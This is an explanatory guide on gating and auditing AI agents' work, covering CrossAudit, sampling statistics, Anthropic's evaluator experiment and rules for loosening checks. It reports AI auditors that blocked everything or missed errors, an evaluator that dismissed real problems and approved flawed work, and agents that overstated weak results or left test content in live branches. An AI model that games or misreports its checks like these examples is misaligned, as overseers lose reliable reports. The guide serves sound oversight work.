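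Screening errors are hard to find by random checks, because most papers in a search are irrelevant. Suppose 50 of 5,000 papers are relevant, and the agent discards 4,900 papers, including five relevant ones. A random check of 100 discarded papers has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the five. It's better to reread the 100 that the agent came closest to keeping. Accuracy is also a poor measure, because an agent that discarded all 5,000 papers would be 99% accurate. The hospital can test the agent on an earlier review whose relevant studies people have already agreed on, though the result may overstate the agent's performance if the model saw that review in training.

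Fixed code can confirm that a source exists and contains a given number, but the agent may still misreport what the number means. For example, a paper may give 14% as the share of patients who dropped out, while the agent reports it as the benefit of reminders. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), which tests automatic checks on agents' claims, found that checks based on matching words accepted some claims they should have rejected. It recommends having people or an independent model separately judge whether the source supports the claim.

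### CrossAudit, step by step

Dong and Chen (2026), in *CrossAudit*, describe a gate for research agents that combines fixed checks with a model reviewer. They published it in August 2026 for scientific computing, but the hospital could apply the same steps to its review:

1. A person writes a rulebook. Each rule has a number and a condition that a reader can decide from the files, such as "every result in the table has a page number and a quoted passage".
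2. The research agent submits one piece of work, such as the results of ten trials, as an exact version in version control.
3. Fixed checks run first and look for problems such as missing units or sources. A failure blocks the work, and no model can overrule it.
4. An auditor model from another vendor reads the submitted files but not the research agent's instructions or reasoning. It can block the work only by citing a rule. Its comments on matters of judgment don't hold anything up. If its report cites no rule at all, a person takes over.
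5. The research agent corrects blocked work and submits a new version. If the work still hasn't passed after three rounds, a person decides.
6. A program writes a receipt that ties the verdict to that version of the files, the rulebook and the audit report. If someone changes a number afterwards, the receipt no longer matches.
7. The next piece of work, or the publication of a claim, goes ahead only with a valid and current receipt.

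The research agent can't write to the auditor's records, and the auditor can't write to the research files. But in Dong and Chen's public version, the audit is only advisory until the user connects the last step to the version-control system's own restrictions.

Dong and Chen tested three checkers on 30 pieces of synthetic research work. Ten were clean, and the other 20 contained 43 planted defects in total.

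| Checker | Planted defects found | Clean pieces blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | 17 of 43 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude-based auditor | 38 of 43 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 auditor | 41 of 43 | 10 of 10 |

The GPT-5.1 auditor found the most defects, but its verdicts were worthless because it blocked all 30 pieces, just as a program that always answered "blocked" would have. Part of the cause seems to be a rule that required a source for "each numeric entry", which GPT-5.1 applied to numbers the rule's author hadn't meant to cover. In response, Dong and Chen decided to define the rule's scope more precisely.

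The trial doesn't show that an auditor from another vendor is better. A fixed program wrote the test material, so neither auditor judged the work of its own model family. Each configuration ran only once, and the trial tested the checkers separately instead of the whole process from block to repair and admission. Another vendor's model audited the project and found that the answer key had been public from the start. Dong and Chen accepted this and withdrew their claim that the test was blind.

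A variant of CrossAudit also supervises Dong's own chemistry research. By 3 August 2026, it had completed 21 audits and raised 23 distinct problems, and later audits confirmed that the research agent had repaired 20 of them. The median audit took six minutes. But nobody compared the audited work with unaudited work or recorded how much human attention the repairs took, so these results can't be used in a break-even calculation.

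While preparing a later study, Dong and Chen found a good reason to leave arithmetic to fixed code. They told an auditor to convert units before claiming that two numbers disagreed. It quoted the right conversion constant but then made multiplication errors up to 20 times as large as the discrepancy it was judging. A four-line script got the same comparison right every time.

### Where fixed checks and model auditors fail

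*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) followed this up in November with larger tests. In one, fixed checks compared each report with its results file and run log. They caught all 49 cases in which the three disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and identified the real fault in 21.

The hospital's review could fail in the same way. If the agent writes 14% in the table and 41% in the report, a program will detect the mismatch. But if the agent misreads a trial and writes 41% in both, the two files match, and someone has to compare them with the original paper to find the error.

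In another test, Dong planted faults in 140 datasets. A fixed program based on each dataset's documentation flagged 92, the auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Since the true number is known, this also tests the estimate from two searches. Both checkers flagged 45 of the same datasets, so the estimate is 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133, which is fairly close to 140. The estimate probably worked well because the checkers were so different.

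The auditor's instructions greatly affected how often it blocked correct work. When Dong gave it a whole scientific problem and one step of the code, it flagged 68.7% of the correct steps, sometimes because a step didn't solve the whole problem. Instructions that focused on the step reduced this to 36.0%, but the share of defective steps it caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. A gate that blocked a third of sound work would still create a lot of extra work for most teams. In the other tests, some flags on items Dong had treated as clean pointed to real defects, so a team should review apparent false blocks before counting them as errors.

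An auditor from a different vendor wasn't clearly better either. On ordinary code, eight readings by another vendor's auditor caught 30.0% of defective programs and blocked 16.0% of correct ones. A stronger model from the original vendor caught far fewer defective programs but blocked only 3.3% of correct ones. When Dong counted minor findings as well as blocking ones, the stronger model caught more than the other vendor's auditor. Dong also changed the model's settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the vendor.

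### When the work needs an expert

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied errors that are much harder to write rules for. They gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use per question. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

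Reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The reviewers objected that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. A program could confirm every number in such a paper without detecting that problem.

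The agents also had AI reviewers, which never accepted either paper in dozens of rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If acceptance had been a condition of finishing, the AI reviewers would have blocked both papers. But the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers would have accepted a good paper, and a reviewer that rejects everything is no more useful than the auditor that blocked all 30 pieces of work.

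Two papers are a small sample. The experts knew that an agent had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but newer models may do better.

Expert judgment also varies. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. For a review that will affect patients, the hospital could ask two experts to judge the conclusion separately and then discuss any disagreement.

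### Machine-checked and unchecked proofs

Mathematics has a much stronger check than most research. People or models can write a proof in the programming language Lean so that a computer can verify every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

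A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributes the corrections to an internal audit.

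Lean would reject a formal proof if a sign error broke one of its steps. Without a Lean version, someone has to find such an error by reading. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted by Infobae, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the ones without Lean proofs. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for either group, because experts are still checking the rest.

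A Lean check covers only the formal version of a proof, which may differ from the version people read. In September, OpenAI published a written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, with accompanying Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the code often uses stronger conditions than the written proof, so the code can't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen, who led the study, still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The written proof may therefore need its own check even if the theorem is true.

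Lean can't detect a missing source either. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, included a Lean certificate for every result. Experts then spent days reading the nearly 250-page paper and told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. The proofs could still be valid, but readers would get the wrong impression of what was new.

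The hospital can fully automate only a small part of its review in this way. A program can recompute the average effect from the table of trials and confirm that it is 6 points, but it can't confirm that the table contains the right trials or that "patients who took their tablets" means the same thing in each trial.

### Why a sample leaves most errors in place

Suppose 10 of the 200 cited claims in the hospital's report are unsupported, which nobody knows yet. A reviewer picks 30 claims at random and compares each with its source. The chance that all ten bad claims are among the 170 she doesn't check is:

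170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191 ≈ 0.19

She therefore has about an 81% chance of finding at least one. On average, though, she finds only 1.5 of the ten.

| Claims checked at random | Chance of finding at least one bad claim | Average number of bad claims left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 81% | 8.5 |
| 51 | 95% | 7.5 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 200 | 100% | 0 |

If she corrects only the bad claims she finds in the sample and releases the report, most of the bad claims remain. If she instead checks the other 170 claims whenever the sample contains a bad one, she would check everything 81% of the time and release all ten bad claims the other 19%.

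A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If all 30 sampled claims are sound, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 18 of the 200 are unsupported. If only one of the 200 is wrong, the sample will miss it 85% of the time, even if that claim is the recommended dose.

A sample is still useful for estimating the error rate and for deciding whether to send a whole report back to the agent. Deming's all-or-none rule then gives the best policy for one report, which is to check either every claim or none. Checking a claim costs $6 if it takes six minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If 5% of claims are unsupported, checks are perfect and repairs are free, checking every claim is worthwhile when an unsupported claim would cost more than $120.

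As with the shop's tasks, different kinds of claims need separate calculations. Suppose 40 of the 200 claims give trial results or doses, and the other 160 are background, such as how many people have high blood pressure. The reviewer should check all 40 and could check a sample of the background claims. When she finds a bad claim, she should also check every other claim that cites the same paper.

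### What Cochrane and its partners ask for

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, issued a joint position on AI in November 2025 with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025) permits review authors to use AI with human oversight. They remain responsible for the review and for the decision to use AI, and they should fully report any use that "makes or suggests judgements".

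In the hospital's review, an agent that recommends which papers to discard is suggesting judgments, so the authors would have to report it. To do this well, they could record the following (the list is a suggestion, not Cochrane's wording):

- the tool, its version and the dates of use
- the stages it worked on and its instructions
- who checked its decisions, and how many they checked
- how often those people overruled it

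The last item is especially useful to a later reader. "Two reviewers reread 300 discarded papers and restored four" describes a check that someone else can repeat, while "a person oversaw the screening" could describe careful work or a quick signature.

Authors also have to show that AI won't compromise the review, according to NYMC's *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, a summary from a medical college library. Cochrane is still studying how well AI tools work. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* reports that Cochrane chose the two tools from 48 submissions and that their selection isn't an endorsement. In March 2026, Cochrane issued guidance on how authors may use AI at each stage of a review.

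### A private briefing and a treatment review

The checks the hospital's report needs depend on who will use it. Suppose a manager only wants to prepare for a meeting with a company that sells reminder software. An unsupported claim might cost her an average of $20 in confusion and follow-up questions. Checking all 200 claims would cost $1,200 and avoid a loss of about $200. She would do better to spend 48 minutes checking the eight claims she plans to rely on.

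If the report will decide how the hospital treats thousands of patients, an unsupported claim might cost an average of $10,000. The same $1,200 would then avoid a loss of about $100,000. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Private briefing | Review that will guide treatment or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Search | One search, with a note of what it covered | Two searches by different methods, and a test with known studies |
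| Screening | No second look | People decide the close calls |
| Claims | A program confirms that the sources exist, and the reader opens the important ones | A person compares every claim with its source |
| Conclusion | The reader's own judgment | Two experts who first judge it separately |
| Record | The report and its links | Also the search terms, discarded papers with reasons, table of results and use of AI |

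The work in the right-hand column should start before the agent does, because a second search may change every later stage. If the hospital waits until the report is finished, one missing trial may force it to redo the screening, the table and the conclusion.

A briefing can also become a policy document without anyone deciding that it should. The manager might forward hers to the committee that writes the hospital's treatment guidelines, and the 200 citations would make it look thoroughly checked. The committee can prevent this by refusing to base guidelines on any report that lacks the fuller record. The manager could still send her briefing as a reason to start a proper review.

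## Testing whether a gate earns its cost, and when to loosen it

Most of the break-even calculations so far have used invented error rates. A team can replace these with its own measurements if it starts measuring before the gate goes live. Otherwise, it will have no record of how the work went without the gate to compare with later results. Nguyen and Tran's study lacks this comparison.

### A trial in six steps

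Suppose the online shop runs a trial to decide whether to gate its agent's changes to the discount rules. It keeps its existing controls on throughout.

1. **Record a baseline.** For a month, the shop notes how many changes it accepts, which turn out to be defective, what each defect costs, and how much time and model use each change takes. It defines "defective" beforehand, so that nobody can adjust the definition to suit the result.
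2. **Run the gate in shadow mode.** The gate records a verdict on every new change but stops nothing. Neither the agent nor the engineer sees the verdict, because either might act on it.
3. **Estimate false blocks and false passes.** Someone with more time than the gate's reviewer examines every change the gate would have blocked and a random sample of the rest.
4. **Switch the gate on for part of the work.** A program assigns whole jobs to the gate at random. If it assigned single steps, a gated step could affect the ungated ones after it.
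5. **Compare total cost.** For each group, the shop adds up checks, repairs, waiting, people's time and the losses from defects that got through.
6. **Repeat the trial when the model changes.**

For the third step, the shop needs to examine only the changes the gate would have blocked. Suppose the gate checks 400 changes in shadow mode and would have passed 336 and blocked 64, of which 28 are defective and 36 are sound. If each defect causes a loss of $1,000 and the other costs are the same as before, blocking the 28 would have saved $25,200, while the checks and false blocks would have cost $7,440. The gate would therefore save a net $44.40 per change.

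The sample of passed changes shows roughly how many defects the gate misses. If the examiner checks 112 of the 336 and finds four defects, the best estimate is 12 defects across all 336, but the true number could be from about 5 to nearly 30.

Shadow mode can't show what an agent does after a block. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to recheck its work. It ran deployment tests, left the test content in the live branches and failed the task, while a run without the request passed. The shop needs the fourth step to find out whether its own agent does this.

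For the fifth step, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a ratio called the Verification Tax, which divides the cost of tests, reviews, security checks and rework by the cost of generating the work. A low ratio may only mean that people skipped tests or approved changes without reading them, so comparing two gates by this ratio is fair only if they let through about the same number of defects.

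### How many tasks a fair comparison needs

If defects are rare, the fourth step needs a lot of tasks to show that the gate reduces them. Let p₁ be the share of defective work without the gate and p₂ the share with it. The number of tasks in each group should be about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size.

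| Defective without the gate | Defective with it | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | About 80 |
| 10% | 3% | About 190 |
| 4% | 2% | About 1,140 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,670 |

If the shop's agent makes 50 changes a week, detecting a fall from 4% to 2% would take 46 weeks. The shop would probably have switched to another model by then. Comparing financial losses can take even longer, because one very expensive defect can outweigh hundreds of cheap ones.

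A small team should therefore use shadow mode to estimate how many defects the gate would stop. It can use the live trial mainly to measure waiting times and see how the agent reacts to blocks, since both need far fewer tasks.

### Planted defects

A team can also put known faults into sound work and count how many the gate catches. If it catches 35 of 50, its true catch rate for such faults is probably between 56% and 81%. To find 50 natural faults instead, at a 4% fault rate, someone would have to examine about 1,250 pieces of work thoroughly.

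The planted faults should resemble ones that have caused trouble before. For instance, the shop could reintroduce the rounding error in partial refunds or restore an expired discount. It should also include some untouched work to measure false blocks. A separate control must stop every planted fault from reaching customers, even if the gate passes it.

Planted defects also test whether human reviewers are still paying attention. For example, Anthropic showed testers a dangerous command among ordinary permission requests, and most approved it.

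But people can plant only faults they can imagine, and these are often easier to find than real ones. A reviewer may spot a wrong refund amount but miss that the agent misunderstood which customers qualify for refunds. The test also doesn't measure how often the agent makes mistakes. If mistakes are rare, a gate could catch every planted fault and still cost more than it saves. If the gate catches 90% of planted faults but customers keep reporting defects, the team should plant faults more like the ones customers found.

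### Anthropic's experiment

*Harness design for long-running application development*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, is an engineer's account of building whole applications with and without an evaluator. The engineer gave the same one-sentence request, for a program for making retro video games, to one agent running Claude Opus 4.5 and to a group of three agents.

In the group, a planner expanded the request into a specification, and a builder worked through it one feature at a time. Before each stage, the builder and an evaluator agreed on the criteria for completing it. One stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator used the running program as a customer would and graded it for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the builder had to fix it.

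| | Lone agent | Planner, builder and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| What worked | The editors opened and characters appeared on screen | The editors were better, and the engineer could play the game |
| What didn't | The characters didn't respond to any input | A character overlapped a platform, and a wall was too high to jump |

The evaluator's reports were specific enough for the builder to act on. In one, the evaluator found that a rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging.

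It took several rounds of work to get reports like that. At first, the evaluator would find a real problem, dismiss it as minor and approve the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in features several menus deep. The $200 doesn't include this tuning time, so a team should add it to the cost of a model reviewer.

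The engineer then tried to simplify the process. A drastic cut made the results worse, and it was unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed to work in stages, and the evaluator could check the program at the end instead of after every stage. The engineer kept the planner because the builder attempted less without it.

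The simplified group built a music production program in 3 hours and 50 minutes for $124.70. The evaluator still found serious gaps, such as a record button that didn't record. The finished program had a working mixer and song editor, and the engineer made a short piece of music with it. The program was far from professional quality, partly because the evaluator couldn't hear the music.

The evaluator's three checks cost $10.39, but the two rounds of repairs that followed cost $42.77. Counting only the evaluator's fee would understate the cost of verification by a factor of five. The Verification Tax, which is the cost of checks and repairs divided by the cost of planning and the first build, was about 0.74.

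Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't do the task reliably alone, which fits the break-even condition. If each defect cost $1,000 and a better model lowered the error rate to 2%, the discount gate would lose $6.32 per change. But a 2% error rate may still be too high for the payment upgrade, even if it would be fine for a game.

The experiment is weak evidence for the size of the benefit. It compares only two runs, and the engineer who designed the process also judged the results. The planner expanded the request to 16 features, including sound and animation, so some of the $200 paid for a bigger product rather than checks. For the music program, Anthropic reports no comparison run by an agent working alone.

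Written criteria may also help without any gate. In an earlier web-design experiment by the same engineer, the agent's first drafts were noticeably better when it had the grading criteria, before any feedback from the evaluator. In a fairer test, several lone agents and several agents with an evaluator would all get the planner's specification and the criteria, and someone else would judge the results.

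### Comparisons with and without checks

In a much larger study, Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways to organise checks, using seven models. Their coding tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs. In some designs, the agent's claim triggered a rejection and the same agent had to keep working. In others, a separate, cheaper model examined the work and returned its findings to the agent.

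*SWE-VERIFIER* reports another comparison on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. In one version, the agent proposed three actions at every step and used its own model to choose one. In another, a small model trained for the job selected the steps at which to request alternatives, about 3% of the total.

| Check added | Change in tasks solved | Cost compared with no check |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the claim, Terminal-Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | +2.1 to +6.0 points | 1.60 to 1.76 times |
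| Separate model, Terminal-Bench | +5.9 to +9.5 points | 1.13 to 1.25 times |
| Rejecting the claim, SWE-bench Verified | +4.1 to +6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.56 times |
| Separate model, SWE-bench Verified | +3.9 to +6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.04 times |
| Agent's own model at every step (*SWE-VERIFIER*) | −0.2 points | 3.35 times |
| Small trained model on selected steps | +1.7 points | 1.09 times |

On Terminal-Bench, the best separate review raised the cost per solved task by at most about 7%, while the best rejection design raised it by at least 44%. The small model's figure of 1.09 excludes the cost of running that model.

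The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When Zhang and colleagues' harness automatically prompted models to run and check their work before finishing, Qwen3.7-Max's solve rate on Terminal-Bench rose by 10.7 percentage points and DeepSeek V4-Flash's fell by the same amount. Each result is based on about 90 runs, so chance may explain some of the gap. The researchers also chose tasks of mixed difficulty to make changes easier to see, so another team's gains could well be smaller.

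Frequent checks may save steps by preventing detours, but probably not enough to cover the cost of checking every step with the agent's own model. *SWE-VERIFIER* calculates that, at typical prices, such an agent would have to finish in 66% fewer steps to break even. The largest reduction it observed was 19%.

*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tested checks on larger pieces of work. The agents built 32 features for five open-source projects, writing a specification, a plan and a task list before any code. In half of the runs, the system also searched the existing code before each stage and checked the result afterwards. With these steps, the average quality score from an AI judge rose from 3.51 to 3.66 out of 5, and the average time rose from 24.0 to 37.2 minutes.

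People didn't share the AI judge's preference. In a blinded comparison covering six of the features, they cast 19 votes for the version without the extra checks, 8 for the version with them and 33 for a tie. Six features are too few to show that the checks made things worse, but the votes don't support the AI judge's higher score. The projects' own tests couldn't show which version was better either, because nearly all of them passed in every version. All plans were approved automatically, so the experiment isn't evidence about human approval.

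In other comparisons, gates had almost no benefit or made results worse. In *Adaptive Multimodal Agents-Based Framework for Automatic Workflow Execution* (2026), a verifier on its own raised the agents' average score by 0.07 points and slightly lowered their score on shopping tasks. A more informative record of earlier steps added 6.5 points. If an agent fails because it lacks information, providing that information may help more than adding a gate.

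*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six multi-agent workflows. Five of the six were less accurate overall, including one that used more than four times as many tokens. In a sample of 371 maths problems from that workflow, discussion between the agents turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6. These workflows weren't gates, and they used GPT-4.1, an old model. But a gate that sends sound work back for changes also risks making it worse.

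### Rules for loosening a gate

A gate that was worth keeping last year may not be now. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a similar change with another kind of control, regular restarts. Engineers added them because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when its working memory was running out. Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so the restarts became a burden.

Suppose a new model lowers the discount agent's error rate from 10% to 2%, and the agent makes 1,000 changes a month. The shop could then check a random sample instead of every change. In the table, a defect costs $1,000 if it escapes, and the gate catches 70% of the defects in the changes it checks.

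| Changes checked | Monthly cost of the gate beyond what it saves | Average number of defects that escape before it catches one |
|---|---|---|
| All | $6,320 | 0.4 |
| One in four | $1,580 | 4.7 |
| One in ten | $632 | 13.3 |

The last column doesn't depend on the error rate. If the agent suddenly gets worse, the gate catches its first defect sooner, but the same number will have escaped by then. The shop samples in case this happens, and has to decide whether to risk about five escaped defects or about thirteen.

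The shop could adopt these rules:

1. Check every change until 100 in a row have passed a thorough audit, the number calculated earlier for this gate.
2. Then check one change in four. A program chooses them at random, so the agent can't predict which ones.
3. After a confirmed defect that would have cost more than $500, return to checking everything and look again at the changes accepted since the last clean check.
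4. Return to full checks when the model, its instructions or the kind of task changes.
5. Never sample actions that nobody can undo.

Without the $500 limit in the third rule, trivial mistakes would keep sending the shop back to full checks. The fifth rule matches Anthropic's advice to ask the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. A clean record on discount changes also doesn't justify relaxing the gate on deleting customer records, since the agent may be much worse at a task it rarely does.

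A team can also loosen a gate by shortening each check. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the share of tasks solved was 62.7% with one round of separate review, 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four. Dropping the last two rounds would therefore lower the share by only half a percentage point. When loosening a gate, the team should remove one part at a time, as the Anthropic engineer learned to do.

### Work that needs no gate

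A gate can't save more than the average loss from defects. Suppose someone wants a rough game to see whether an idea is fun, and a single agent can build one for $9. If half of the attempts fail and the only loss is the price of another attempt, a perfect check would save at most $4.50. It's cheaper to try the game and run the agent again if it doesn't work.

The same is true of other throwaway work, such as a script that renames copies of files, or three alternative designs when the team will keep only one. An OpenAI team used minimal gates on its internal product for similar reasons, although it kept its code.

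A task is disposable only if the agent can't damage anything else while doing it. An agent making a throwaway chart could do permanent harm if it has write access to the live customer database. It should get a copy of the data and no access to the original.

Disposable work can end up in serious use, like the hospital manager's briefing. To prevent this, the shop could give every prototype an expiry date and have a program delete it then unless someone has submitted it to the gate.

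### The price of waiting

Some analysts think that waiting to add controls costs more than it saves. In ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, David Menninger of the research firm ISG says that adding controls to finished AI projects is the biggest governance cost in many companies and can delay a launch by months. Enza Iannopollo of Forrester, another research firm, recommends testing controls during the pilot.

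These are informed opinions, but neither analyst compares projects that added controls early with similar projects that added them late. Menninger cites a study of 1,200 uses of AI in which finishing a project would cost, on average, twice what the company had already spent. That figure covers all the remaining work, including governance.

Only about a third of the projects in the same study had reached production, which is also a reason not to build everything early. Suppose a gate would cost $2,000 to build during a pilot and $10,000 to add later. Building it early is cheaper on average only if the chance of needing it is above 20%. A manual gate may not last anyway, since ITPro warns that checks that work for ten AI projects can break down at a hundred.

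The analysts' case is strongest for things a team can't add later, such as a baseline from before the gate was turned on or the name of an approver that no system saved. During the pilot, a team can set up separate accounts for agents, basic logs and a point in the release process where a check could block a change, all of which take fairly little work at the start. It can then run the check in shadow mode and wait until it has its own figures before deciding whether the check should block anything.
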